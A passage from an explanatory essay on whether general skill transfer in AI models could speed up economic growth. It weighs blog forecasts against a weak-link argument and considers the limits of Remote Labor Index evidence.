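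OpenAI's o3 could search in the middle of its reasoning only months after DeepSeek released R1, which could not search. Further training also taught other models to ask better questions and keep track of requirements, and some of these gains carried over to new kinds of task. If one method can improve every skill, the missing-piece argument was closer to the truth than it seemed from the slow start.

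The blog Bayesian Investor makes a related argument against Jones and Tonetti. It argues that AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. If so, historical data on single-purpose machines would be a poor guide, because a general learner could remove many weak links at about the same time. The blog expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones. It expects some weak links, such as energy supplies, to remain after 2030, but few that involve human labour.

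If so, the skills would improve together, and their complementarity would produce rapid change instead of preventing it. Because the skill levels are multiplied, a rise in all five from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the share of acceptable jobs from 17% to 59%.

The timing fits this explanation, but over the same period developers also built larger models, longer context windows and better scaffolds, and spent far more on each task. The results from the Remote Labor Index can't separate these influences. The examples of transfer are also narrow. When a model learns to ask about a database and then asks better questions about software, it has transferred a skill between two similar kinds of work, both of which a program can grade.

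Open-ended work, where developers can't easily reward good judgement, is a harder test. The models' designs for new AI tests have improved, so some ability may be carrying over from work that programs can grade. METR can't yet measure how fast this is happening. If judgement improves much more slowly than the other skills, open-ended work will still depend on people, whose time will limit how many agents they can usefully direct.
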